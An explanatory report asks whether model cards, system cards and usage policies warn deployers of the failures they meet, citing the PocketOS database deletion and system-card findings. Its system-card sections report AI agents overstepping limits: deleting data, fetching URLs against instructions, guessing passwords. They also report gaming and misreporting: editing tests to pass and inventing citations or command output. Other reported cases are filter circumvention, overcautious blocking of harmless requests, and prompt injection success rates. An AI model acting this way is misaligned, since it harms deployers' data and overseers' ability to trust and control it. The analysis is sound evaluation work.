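# Does Model Documentation Predict the Failures That Deployers Hit?

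## What is model documentation, and when does it predict a failure?

Model documentation is the written material that companies publish about an AI model: what it is for, how it performed in tests, what failures its makers know about, and what people may and may not do with it. Most businesses that use AI don't train a model but buy access to one, or buy a tool that another company built on one. Apart from their own tests, these documents are most of what they can learn about the model before deploying it. A document can be accurate without telling a careful reader which failures to expect, so it helps to define precisely what counts as a prediction.

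### From developer to deployer

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses, together with all the backups. The deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours, according to the incident record OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). (An agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by running commands, as well as writing text.)

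Anthropic is the model developer because it trained the model, Claude Opus 4.6. The product vendor is the company that sells Cursor, a code editor that uses models like Claude. PocketOS is the deployer because it used the tool and had to answer to the rental companies. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that the agent had production-level access to a fourth company, Railway, the cloud provider that hosted PocketOS's data.

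Researchers call an arrangement like this an AI supply chain. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes whoever receives a component as downstream of whoever supplied it, so Cursor is downstream of Anthropic and upstream of PocketOS. Chains also extend upstream to hardware makers and the people who label training data, and downstream to end users. They can be shorter too, as when a law firm builds an in-house tool directly on a developer's programming interface (API), with no vendor between it and the developer.

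Each company in the chain knows about a different part of the risk. Anthropic has test results for the model but can't know which passwords a startup will give it. Cursor's maker knows what instructions and permissions its editor adds. PocketOS knew where its backups were. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) lists three reasons why the company at the end of the chain may be unaware of a risk: suppliers withhold what they know, probably for commercial reasons; suppliers haven't noticed the risk either; or the risk arises only from the way the parts interact and doesn't show until someone uses the whole system. More candid documentation would solve the first problem, but it would not reveal a risk that no supplier has noticed, and it would reveal little about one that exists only in a particular customer's setup.

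### The documents

Most of the documentation that developers publish today derives from the model card. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, after a series of commercial systems had errors that came to light only when they hurt someone. Face recognition software, for example, worked badly on darker-skinned women. They wanted every released model to come with a record of one to two pages, with nine sections covering topics including basic details, intended uses, test data, results and caveats. Warning labels on food and toys inspired the part on out-of-scope uses. The sample entries are concrete. For example, one rules out texts shorter than 100 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

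The proposal asked developers to break their results down by condition, such as lighting and humidity for a face detector, and to state the likelihood and size of possible harms or admit that these were unknown. In the worked example, a card for a model that detects smiles, the false discovery rate is much higher for older men, meaning that a larger share of the model's "smiling" verdicts about them are wrong. A deployer can act on that information. Mitchell and colleagues also conceded that a card's quality depends on the integrity of whoever fills it in, and practice has supported this. In a 2024 study of 32,111 cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, the sections on evaluation and limitations were among those that developers completed least often, according to The AI Research Center's essay *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports*. *Current Model Cards Are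 Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) finds that a model's download count does not indicate how complete its governance documentation is.

System cards came out of the concern that a model is only one component of a product. In *Blueprints of Trust*, Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) repeat a common comparison of a model to an engine, which needs a chassis, wheels and steering to make a car. They credit Meta with formalising the system card, on the argument that risk depends on the whole product rather than the model alone. Meta's cards explain, for example, how Facebook and Instagram rank posts. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the term now means the long report that accompanies a major release. OpenAI describes its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) as a detailed report of its work to understand and reduce the model's safety risks before deployment. Other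 companies use different labels (Google publishes model cards, Microsoft publishes Transparency Notes), so a document's name is a poor guide to its contents.

A developer's report, whatever it is called, can't cover what another company builds afterwards. *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* points out that adding browsing or other tools to a product can change its risks while the model card remains entirely accurate.

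A usage policy sets rules for how a model may be used. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* binds everyone who submits inputs to the company's models, including the end users of other firms' products. It forbids some uses and sets conditions on others. For example, a qualified person must review legal advice before it goes to an individual who might rely on it. OpenAI's *Usage policies* rule out tailored legal or medical advice without a licensed professional. The data platform Databricks keeps a copy of them in its own documentation, which is one way such rules reach downstream users. A reader can infer from a review requirement that a hazard exists, because review would be unnecessary if the output were always right, but not how large the hazard is.

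Product documentation is the manual for people who build with a model or use a tool. On Anthropic's developer site, the menu around the *Claude 3 model card* lists guides to developing test cases and strengthening guardrails, as well as notices of which models the company is retiring. Vendors also write manuals for their tools. Release notes are short notices of what changed between versions. They matter because a vendor can swap the model inside a tool without changing how the tool looks.

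Keeping up with model documentation takes work. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* index page lists an addendum to the GPT-6 Luna card, dated October 29, 2026, and an addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card that concerns a different model, GPT-6.1 Terra. A deployer who read only the original cards would have missed both. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) describes documentation in general as fragmented, with information scattered across white papers, code repositories, cards and blog posts, and versioning that is ad hoc or absent.

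### Four tests for a prediction

Four questions separate a document that predicts a failure from one that merely remains true when the failure happens.

- Type: does the document name this kind of failure?
- Rate: does it give a figure for how often the failure happens, and out of how many attempts?
- Conditions: does it identify the circumstances that bring the failure on?
- Reach: did the warning get to the deployer, along with something to do about it?

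An invented warning, "the model may make mistakes", shows how these tests work. It covers a deleted database, a refund policy that a chatbot made up, and a court case that never existed, so on a generous reading it passes the test of type. It fails on rate because it is equally true of a model that errs in one answer out of ten and a model that errs in one out of ten million. It also states no conditions. Even if the vendor prints it under every answer, where every deployer will see it, deployers can act on it only by checking everything, which would use up much of the time the tool was meant to save.

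Here is another invented warning: "In 2 of every 1,000 sessions where the agent could write to live data, it deleted something the user wanted to keep. Give it read-only access." A deployer can compare this with their own setup, estimate how many deletions to expect in a year, and change the permissions. This warning could also turn out to be wrong, whereas no event could contradict "the model may make mistakes", which is a good reason not to count that vaguer warning as a prediction.

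Real warnings often fall between the two. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover consumer services (businesses that build on its API agree to separate terms), warn that output "may not always be accurate" and require users to evaluate it, with human review as appropriate, before they use or share it. The warning gives no error rate, and the closest it comes to a condition is the phrase "in some situations". Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* reports that developers also use disclaimers to shift liability towards users, and a broad warning is more useful for that purpose than a narrow one.

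Test conditions are hard to find even in much longer documents. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely includes a company's precise test conditions, or enough detail to judge whether the result generalises.

### Why a rate needs a denominator

"Rare" is not a rate. Suppose that an agent destroys data in 0.01% of runs, where a run is one task from start to finish. Any single run goes well with probability 0.9999. If the runs are independent, then N of them all go well with probability 0.9999 multiplied by itself N times, so the chance of at least one failure is

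$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^N$$

That comes to about 1% for 100 runs, 10% for 1,000 runs and 63% for 10,000. A million runs bring about 100 failures.

The same failure rate looks different to a vendor than to a single deployer. If a thousand startups each run the agent 100 times, the vendor should expect about ten failures in those 100,000 runs, and can be practically certain that somebody will lose data. But about 990 of the startups will see no failures, and may reasonably conclude from their own experience that the agent is safe.

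Developers can also miss the failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that typical test sets contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. If the true failure rate is 0.01%, a test of 1,000 runs has a 90% chance of finding no failures. Finding none doesn't even exclude a rate of 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million runs, because about one in twenty such tests would still find none at that rate.

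The formula above also treats every run as equally risky, which is unrealistic. Jones and colleagues use a more general version in which each query $i$ has its own probability $p_i$ of producing the bad behaviour:

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1 - p_i)$$

An average failure rate of 0.01% could mean that every query carries that risk, or that one query in 10,000 fails every time and the rest never do. For queries drawn at random from all traffic, the chance of at least one failure in 10,000 is 63% either way. But in the second case, a deployer whose daily routine includes the failing query sees a failure every day, while other deployers see none. A failure rate can therefore mislead when it is reported without the conditions that cause failures. The concentration of much of the risk in a few queries also suggests a way to forecast it. Jones and colleagues extrapolated from the riskiest queries in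 a sample of 900, and 86% of their misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the actual risk across 90,000 queries.

A failure rate also depends on whether it is measured per reply or per conversation. OpenAI estimates that 8.6 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, would violate its harassment policy. If each conversation had ten replies and violations were independent (they probably aren't), about 86 of every 100,000 conversations would contain a violation.

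A failure rate from a deliberately hard test is a share of hard prompts, not of ordinary traffic. GPT-5.6 Sol gave a disallowed answer to about 5% of challenging prompts about sexual content. The forecast rate for ordinary traffic was 0.07%, about seventy times lower. OpenAI states that error rates on the hard set don't represent average traffic, but a reader who sees only the table of scores could easily mistake one for the other. The forecast comes from deployment simulation, which replays real past conversations with an unreleased model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI developed the method, described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, because most pre-release tests offer limited evidence about how often a model will misbehave in use.

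### Prediction is not prevention

Documentation can make a failure foreseeable without preventing it. The deployer may never read the document, or may read it and decide that the time saved is worth a small risk. Sometimes only the vendor can change the setting that would help. The incident doesn't show that the document was poor in any of these cases. A single failure also doesn't refute a published failure rate of 0.01%, just as a year without failures doesn't confirm it.

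People can also prevent failures that nobody predicted. TechSpot reports that in the PocketOS case, a single call to the cloud provider wiped both the database and its backups. A copy that the agent's credentials couldn't reach would have survived, even if nobody at the startup had heard of agents deleting data. Ordinary engineering precautions can prevent many of the failures that documentation leaves out, so it is hard to tell after an incident how much a better warning would have helped.

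### The trouble with looking back

Anyone who searches a 200-page document after an incident will probably find a sentence that fits what happened. Some cards are even longer, such as the 319-page one for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* acknowledges that its writer, who regularly reads system cards, skipped over various things in that one. A small company choosing a code editor is unlikely to read a card more thoroughly.

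A long model card also makes each warning weaker evidence that the failure will occur. If a card names 90% of the failures that later occur and 90% of the possible failures that never do, finding a failure in it is no reason to expect that failure. Checking this requires counting the warnings about failures that never occurred as well as those that proved correct, and that count is uncertain because incident databases are biased.

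Documentation can also change after publication. According to the change log in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on June 25, 2026 the company corrected the alignment risk in the executive summary from "low" to "very low" and fixed its description of how it had run one benchmark. Both edits are minor, but a later reader who wants to know what a deployer could have foreseen needs the version that was online at the time. For PocketOS, that means looking for a sentence that someone setting up Cursor in April 2026 would plausibly have seen, and that would have made them keep the production credentials away from the agent.

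## What do system cards and usage policies tell deployers?

The newest system cards contain hundreds of measurements, but few of them answer the question that a business would probably ask first: how often will this model get ordinary work wrong? Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, runs to 193 pages. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, has about 210. (Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is on general sale, while only vetted individuals and organisations get direct access to Mythos.)

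### Where the pages go

The tables of contents give a rough division by subject, in pages:

| Subject | Opus 5 | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk and cyberattacks | 39 | 45 |
| Misuse, sensitive conversations, bias, attacks on agents | 27 | 31 |
| Alignment, apart from honesty | 36 | 44 |
| Honesty and hallucinations | 5 | 5 |
| Model welfare | 29 | 27 |
| Capability benchmarks | 43 | 40 |
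| Summary, contents, introduction, appendices | 14 | 18 |

Alignment here means whether the model pursues the goals its developer and users intend, and the alignment chapters cover behaviour such as deception and sabotage. Model welfare is about whether the model has experiences or interests that deserve moral concern. The card has more than five times as many pages on model welfare as on honesty and hallucinations, the topic most closely related to failures such as inventing a refund policy or court case.

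Page counts are a crude measure, and this one understates what the cards contain on everyday reliability. The benchmark chapters are in a sense about reliability, because a model that completes 80% of tasks fails the other 20%. But a benchmark usually doesn't distinguish between ways of failing, so an agent that gives up and asks for help scores zero on the task, the same as an agent that wipes the disk.

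Some useful warnings also appear in chapters that most businesses would skip. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) goes through Anthropic's system card of November 2026. The part on biological weapons describes an exercise in which teams of experts worked on difficult scientific tasks with the model's help. Anthropic found that the model showed "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing literature with only shallow relevance to the problem. Anyone who plans to use the model for literature reviews would want to know this, but Anthropic reported it under biological weapons because the exercise tested whether the model could replace scarce weapons expertise.

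OpenAI's release documents for GPT-6 Astra begin with seven points, which OpenAI presents as the most important things to know about the safety of the launch. The *Safety overview* (2026) covers, in order, cyber capabilities, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), alignment, monitoring, how easily the model could evade monitoring, conduct in browsing and workplace settings, and high-risk conversations. None of these points is about factual errors, but the sixth mentions data loss and unauthorised transactions, which would interest a company like PocketOS.

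### Everyday failures, mostly without numbers

The warnings most relevant to a deployer are in the alignment chapter of the Opus 5 card. Before release, Anthropic gave early versions to its own staff and to outside users. Staff complained that the model made overconfident claims, sometimes based on data it had made up, and often retracted them theatrically. The outside users broadly agreed, and added that the model sometimes did less than they had asked and could do worse at higher effort settings, which control how much work it puts into an answer.

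Anthropic also ran an automated review of roughly 1.5 million episodes from the last phase of training. The model "frequently suffered from scope creep", especially in coding, where it added fixes, tests and files that nobody had requested. In one episode, a user asked the model to explain some code, and it noticed a bug and changed the code without asking. The review lists a dozen other behaviours, including making up citations and output from commands the model never ran, editing or deleting tests so that the code would pass, and taking forbidden or possibly irreversible actions without checking with the user first.

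This list does very well on the test of type. A lawyer, a programmer and a database administrator would each find a hazard relevant to their work. It does badly on rate, because it describes frequency only as "frequently" or "some instances". The missing counts are frustrating, since Anthropic knew the total was 1.5 million episodes, but there are decent reasons to omit them. Training exercises differ from customers' work, so a rate measured on them could mislead. The review also relied on summaries written by another model, with full readings of only about 400 transcripts, and this method is much better suited to discovering kinds of behaviour than to counting them.

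Anthropic reports that, during internal use, attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions appeared in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. A completion is normally a single response from the model, and an agent may need hundreds of them to finish one task. If the true rate were 0.01% and completions were independent, a task of 200 completions would have about a 2% chance of including at least one attempt. The real figure could be far lower, since 0.01% is an upper limit and the attempts probably cluster in tasks where a restriction blocks the agent. It could also be higher for a deployer whose agents run into more restrictions than Anthropic's do. Anthropic adds that the model was trying to complete the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own. That distinction is important for judging whether the model is plotting something, but it makes little difference to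 a company whose agent has used a password it wasn't meant to have.

The individual cases may be more useful to a deployer than the rate. In one, a near-final version of Opus 5 was told not to fetch web addresses with command-line tools. It did so anyway, after reasoning that the rule couldn't mean what it appeared to mean, and didn't tell the user. In another, an earlier version was accidentally logged out of a service, guessed common passwords, and then found another way in that someone had left open. These cases suggest that a written instruction is weak protection for anything valuable, and that an agent may find and use whatever access exists. A deployer can respond to both by removing access.

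In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 complies more often than other recent Claude models with system prompts that ask it to state things it knows to be false, when it judges the harm to be low. A system prompt contains the standing instructions that a vendor or deployer gives the model. The deployer of a customer service bot usually writes or approves the system prompt, so a careless line about what to tell customers could cause this failure.

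Anthropic also warns that Fable 5.1's safeguards will block some harmless requests in areas such as cybersecurity, and will do so more often than Opus 5's. A security firm that builds on Fable should therefore plan for refusals during normal operation.

### The exception: prompt injection

Both developers document prompt injection far more thoroughly than ordinary errors. In a prompt injection, someone hides a malicious instruction in something an agent reads, such as a web page or an email, and the agent follows it as if it came from the user.

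For its browser test, Anthropic built 129 environments, each with a professionally written attack, and made ten attempts in each. Without extra safeguards, 3.7% of attempts succeeded against Opus 5 when it used extended thinking. With auto mode, which screens incoming content and blocks dangerous actions, none of the 1,290 attempts succeeded. A deployer learns the type of failure, its rate, the conditions, and which setting to turn on, so this result comes close to passing all four tests.

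It also shows that a more capable model is not always safer. Without safeguards, 29.7% of the attempts succeeded against Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models at the time, compared with 0.93% against the less capable Sonnet 5. With auto mode's safeguards on, no attack succeeded against either model. But auto mode is a feature of Anthropic's own products, so a vendor who builds a browsing tool directly on the API has to find out which protections the API includes.

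Anthropic reports the coding results per attempt and per scenario. An automated attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Against Opus 5 with extended thinking and no added safeguards, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, and the attacker got through at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios. The per-attempt rate is the better guide for a deployer who expects a few stray attacks, while the per-scenario rate is better for one who faces a persistent attacker. Anthropic calls its assumptions deliberately permissive, since real attackers usually can't practise on the target or try hundreds of times without someone noticing.

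Prompt injection results from different developers are hard to compare. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model withstood 99.79% of indirect prompt injections in an internal test, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its failure rate of 0.21% is lower than the 0.56% for Opus 5, but the two companies used different attackers and tasks, so a deployer can't conclude from these figures which model is safer.

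An outside benchmark helps with that problem. Anthropic reports results from one that the security company Gray Swan built with several developers and government institutes in the UK and the US. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison is still a little uneven, because Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards and other companies' models through their public services, which may have had some.

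### Tests that compare models with each other

Developers choose their tests mainly to distinguish one model from the next, which explains much of what confuses deployers in the cards. Anthropic retired an earlier prompt injection benchmark because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. OpenAI dropped two of its own for the same reason. It also built its current safety benchmarks around cases that existing models handled badly, because the older tests had become too easy.

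Dropping a test from the cards once every model passes it is sensible for a developer, who learns nothing more from it. But deployers lose useful information, because a test on which failures stay rare from one release to the next is good evidence of reliability. OpenAI also warns that scores from previous cards should generally not be compared directly with new ones, because policies, graders and datasets change. Deployers therefore can't use the scores to plot a trend across releases.

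The wording reflects the same purpose. According to OpenAI, Astra is "significantly less likely" than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions in browsing and workplace settings. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. The overview doesn't give the number of flags. Astra would have about 1,350 if Sol drew them in 5% of tasks, but only 13 or 14 if Sol drew them in 0.05%. Halving the rate is an improvement in either case, but a company deciding whether to give an agent access to its production systems would want to know which case applies.

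Launch announcements have a simpler form of this problem. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) opens with what the models did before release, including software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible and a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. A business deciding whether to attempt its own migration would also want to know how many attempts failed.

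### The limits that developers state

Both companies are fairly open about the limits of their tests. But each limit applies to a particular chapter or set of scores, and readers have to work out what it means for their own product.

OpenAI repeats for Astra its caveat that error rates on challenging prompts do not represent average traffic. It also ran those tests without system-level safeguards, the filters and monitors that surround the model in use. The hard prompts and the missing safeguards should both make the published failure rate higher than the rate a typical ChatGPT user encounters. Some deployers may not see a lower rate, however. A helpline for people in distress, for example, has traffic much closer to the hard test than to the average. A vendor who uses the model through the API also needs to check which of OpenAI's safeguards still apply.

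The scores for users under 18 come with nearly the same caveat, that they don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in typical use, but OpenAI ran these tests with its protections for teenagers switched on. The first table therefore describes the model alone, while the second, about a page later, describes the model with those protections. A reader who applies the first table's caveat to the second will misread it.

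OpenAI added its broadest caveat on September 9, 2026, six days after release. It explained in the change log that it had expanded on the limits of its alignment tests because "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". A deployer could apply that caution to any system card. The log also records that on September 22 OpenAI corrected Astra's results on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, because it had run the original evaluation with a wrong configuration. Anyone who relied on the card to build a health product in the 19 days between release and the correction was using incorrect figures.

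A correction to a system card can affect a setting that the deployer has to choose. Two days after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic corrected the card to say that the model had done best on Vending-Bench, a test of running a simulated business, at "high" effort rather than "max". A deployer who copied the setting from the original card would have got worse results on that kind of task and probably paid more.

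In the introduction to the Opus 5 card's alignment chapter, Anthropic writes that its testing there "focuses largely on the Claude Opus 5 model itself", with a variety of system prompts and surrounding software, rather than on products such as the Claude app or Claude Code, its coding agent. This is Anthropic's most important limit for deployers, because the testing doesn't focus on behaviour that changes with the product. So when the chapter reports that reckless behaviour has gone down, a company that uses Claude Code should expect some improvement but can't assume the same amount. Cursor is even further from what Anthropic tested, because another firm wrote its instructions, chose its tools and set its permissions.

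In other chapters, the tests differ in scope. Anthropic ran its test of malicious coding requests with Claude Code's standard tools and system prompt, and its browser test inside Claude Cowork, another of its products. In the more recent card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reports that it tested the model as an agent without the additional safeguards it applies in production. For the 5.1 release, it ran its standard safety evaluations on Mythos rather than Fable, although most customers can only buy Fable. Anthropic clearly marks which version it tested each time, but deployers still have to check in each chapter how closely that version resembles the one they will use.

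Some evidence suggests that this difference matters in practice. In the biology exercise from the Fable 5.2 card, the expert teams reported significant operational problems. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic attributed these partly to "specific product surfaces and tool use" rather than to the model's capability. The teams were skilled and had the developer's support, so a small business that connects the same model to its own booking system can expect at least as much trouble of this kind.

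According to the Opus 5 card, Anthropic also asked another of its models, Mythos 5, to compare a near-final draft of the card's alignment chapter with the company's internal discussions. Mythos 5 found the draft honest overall but flagged two main shortfalls. The draft left out how Opus 5 behaves when it directs other agents, where internal reports suggested that Opus 5 can pass on the agents' claims to users without checking them. It also understated how often, by internal measurements, the model made confident claims and later retracted them. Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable, revised the draft, and promised to test multi-agent settings in future.

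The published section on pilot use mentions the pattern of confident claims and retractions but gives no figure for it. Anthropic had a figure from people doing real work, which is the kind deployers need, and left it out of the section where it belonged. Its instructions to the reviewing model mention some general reasons for withholding information: competitive sensitivity, the danger of drawing attention to ways of misusing the model, and findings that the company can't yet stand behind. Anthropic doesn't explain why it omitted the overconfidence figure, but the last reason seems the most likely because the figure was preliminary.

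A deployer can also misread the overall risk rating. Anthropic rated the overall alignment risk of Opus 5 as "very low" and raised its assessment to "low" for Mythos 5.1. Both ratings refer to the risk of catastrophic harm from a misaligned model, so a business could lose all of its customer records without giving Anthropic any reason to change either rating.

### Usage policies: duties without rates

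Usage policies are more relevant to a deployer's daily work because they name fields such as law and medicine and set conditions for use in them. Anthropic's tests cover forbidden uses such as writing malware, building software to monitor people without their consent, and running a fake grassroots campaign to reduce voter turnout.

The three largest developers set broadly similar conditions for high-risk uses. Anthropic and OpenAI both require a professional to be involved in legal advice, and Anthropic also requires the business to disclose that it is using AI. The December 2024 version of Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy bans automated decisions that seriously harm people's rights in fields such as employment, healthcare, finance and law, unless a human supervises them.

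The system cards report test results for the forbidden uses. To test malicious use of Claude Code, for instance, Anthropic wrote 61 prompts that violate its policy and 61 that are sensitive but allowed, and ran each ten times. Opus 5 refused 89% of the malicious requests and helped with 99.8% of the allowed ones. These figures measure how well the model applies Anthropic's policy to other people's requests.

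The Opus 5 card has nothing comparable for the permitted but risky uses, where the duty falls on the deployer. Its introduction points to the policy in one sentence. The nearest thing to a measurement of legal work is a benchmark for legal agents, which takes up about one of the card's 193 pages. Anthropic doesn't use that score to estimate how many errors a reviewing lawyer should expect to find, or otherwise connect it to the review requirement.

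The missing rate matters because reviewers also make mistakes. Suppose that a model makes a serious error in a share $p$ of its memos and that a reviewer catches a share $c$ of those errors. The share of memos that go out with an error is then

$$p \times (1 - c)$$

Suppose a reviewer catches nine in ten of the memos in which a model makes a serious mistake. If the model makes one in 5% of memos, five memos in every thousand reach a client with a serious mistake. If it makes one in 0.1% of memos, one in ten thousand does. A firm using the first model might need a second reviewer, while a firm using the second might reasonably spend less time on each memo. Both firms comply with the policy, but neither can tell from it which error rate its model has.

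Developers can reasonably defend leaving failure rates out of a usage policy. One policy covers every model that a company sells, and the rate depends on the model, the tools and the difficulty of the work, so a single figure would be wrong for most readers. A rule that requires review whatever the rate also still works when the deployer has misjudged the risk. But these arguments don't explain why the rate is also missing from the system card, which covers a single model and is full of numbers.

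### A wider measure of disclosure

The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, shows that thin disclosure extends well beyond these companies. It scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of what they make public about their models and business practices. The average score was about 40, down from 58 in the previous edition. Disclosure was weak on the methods behind tests and on what happens after release. Deployers need the methods to judge whether a score applies to their own work, and information about impact after release is the most direct evidence of how often a model fails in use.

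Some of the drop from 58 to 40 may reflect harder questions rather than greater secrecy, because the researchers changed the indicators between the two editions. The index also predates the 2026 cards, and it measures whether a company discloses something, not whether a small business could use it. A company could raise its score considerably by describing its training data without telling deployers anything new about the risk that its model will invent a refund policy.

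### Documents for release and documents for builders

Developers can answer much of this criticism by pointing out that system cards serve another purpose. Anthropic describes the card as a discussion of a new model's capabilities, safeguards and "responsible deployment decisions", including how the model changes the company's overall assessment of catastrophic risk. That assessment is in a separate document, the Risk Report, which covers all of the company's models. Anthropic also uses outside testers' findings in its launch decisions. Most of the card's 200 pages are relevant to why the company thought it could release the model, including many that are of no use to a deployer such as a car rental company.

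Anthropic's guide for builders, *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, describes how the model behaves differently from Opus 5 and which instructions and software setups address the differences. It covers unattended tasks, tasks that involve several agents, and refusals by the safeguards. A separate page lists what is new in the model, and another gives advice that applies to all current Claude models. Someone setting up an agent will probably get more practical help from these documents than from the system card.

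The reply is fair but incomplete. The length of the welfare chapter doesn't show that Anthropic neglects its customers, but splitting the information across documents makes failures harder to foresee. The measurements are mainly in the card, the advice on settings is in the guide, and the duties are in the policy. A deployer who wants to know how often an agent exceeds its instructions, under what conditions, and what to do about it has to combine at least two documents written for different readers and check that both refer to the same version of the model.

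OpenAI has started to put information about a product in the same document as the tests of its underlying model. On September 29, 2026, it added an appendix to the Astra system card covering dots, its always-on personal agents, which run on Astra. OpenAI could do this because it makes both the model and the product. A product like Cursor belongs to another company, which would have to write the equivalent document itself and would need enough detail from the model's developer to do so.

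## Do documented risks match recorded harms?

The many hazards that developers document may not be the ones that later hurt people. The largest comparison so far is *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović et al., 2025), which covers risks named in model cards on Hugging Face and incidents reported in the press. It compares the two collections as a whole and doesn't match any card to incidents involving that card's model. The study therefore shows what developers worry about in general, but not whether a particular deployer had a warning.

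### From 461,181 cards to 37,401 warnings

In July 2024 the researchers downloaded all 461,181 model cards on the site and searched them for sections on risks, limitations, bias, misuse and similar topics. They found such a section in 64,116 cards, or 14%. About 85% of these sections contained nothing of substance. In 52,983 cards, the developer had left the site's template unchanged, including its request to describe the risks. Only 9,668 cards, about 2% of the total, contained an actual warning.

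From these cards, OpenAI's model GPT-4o extracted 37,401 mentions of risks, about four per card. It then sorted them into seven categories taken from the MIT Risk Repository, a collection of 967 risks that researchers have named in published frameworks. GPT-4o also sorted 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures drawn mostly from news reports. The shares came out as follows:

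| Category | Developers' mentions | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and toxic content | 44% | 27% |
| Capability failures and other system limitations | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation, including hallucination | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | over 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 2% |

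The two risk categories that developers mention most account for just over half of the incidents, and Rao and colleagues conclude that the developers' concerns are valid. The largest gap between developers' risks and recorded incidents is in malicious use, such as deepfake scams. Researchers came closer in that category, which makes up 17% of the risks they list, but 18% of their risks concern socioeconomic and environmental harm, which makes up only 4% of incidents. Rao and colleagues defend this emphasis because slow, diffuse harms take longer to appear and are harder for journalists to trace.

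The gap in malicious use matters less to most deployers than its size suggests, because the victim of a deepfake scam usually has no connection to any business that built a product on the model. A deleted database or an invented refund policy would normally count as a capability failure or misinformation. Without malicious use in either column, misinformation makes up about 17% of the remaining incidents but still only about 10% of the mentions. Its share of developers' warnings had also fallen to about a third of its October 2022 level, although ChatGPT had since brought chatbots into ordinary businesses.

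### What matching shares can't show

Warnings and incidents can be divided among risk types in the same proportions even when no model card lists the failure its model went on to have. Suppose one developer warns only about bias and its model leaks private data, while another warns only about leaks and its model turns out to be biased. Bias and leaks would each make up half of the warnings and half of the incidents.

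A mismatch doesn't prove that developers missed something, either. If every card named each of the seven categories once, malicious use would receive 14% of the mentions, well below its share of incidents, even though no card had left it out. In the actual cards, malicious use received about 4% of the 37,401 mentions, or about 1,500, so at most about 15% of the 9,668 cards with any warnings mentioned it.

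The cards and the incidents also mostly concern different systems. Most cards on Hugging Face come from individuals and small teams rather than frontier laboratories. The incidents include a warehouse robot that ruptured a can of bear spray and a Google image search in which the first female "CEO" was a Barbie doll. The study also did not require a card to predate an incident, so it can't distinguish risks that were predicted from risks that were documented after the harm occurred.

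Copying may distort the shares too. Of the 64,116 risk sections, 96% were exact duplicates, and Rao and colleagues suspect that many developers reuse the card of the model they adapted. They included every copy in the comparison, reasoning that a harm can also appear in several news reports. But the AI Incident Database merges reports about the same event (its 869 incidents came from 4,406 reports), so only the developers' data contains repeats, and a widely copied paragraph about bias could count hundreds of times. Copying perhaps had little effect on the largest categories, because the paper also gives 44% and 37% for its catalogue of 2,863 distinct risks.

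GPT-4o's sorting agreed with human labels for 84% of a sample of 50 risks. Because the sample is small, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be between about 71% and 92%. Sorting errors could easily account for the three-point gap in misinformation, but they are much less likely to explain the gap in malicious use. Even if all of the misclassified 16% belonged in that category, the developers' share would rise only to 20%.

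The comparison also counts each warning as one mention, whether it is vague or precise. Some developers gave conditions that a deployer could check, such as trouble with texts longer than 128 tokens or with JPEG compression artefacts. Others wrote that the model "makes mistakes" or "generates confusion".

More recent cards for popular models are fuller but have the same weakness. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* examines the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and finds safety-related information in 75% of cases. Often this is only a general disclaimer that the model may generate harmful content, with no mention of failures the developer had observed.

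### Which failures reach an incident database

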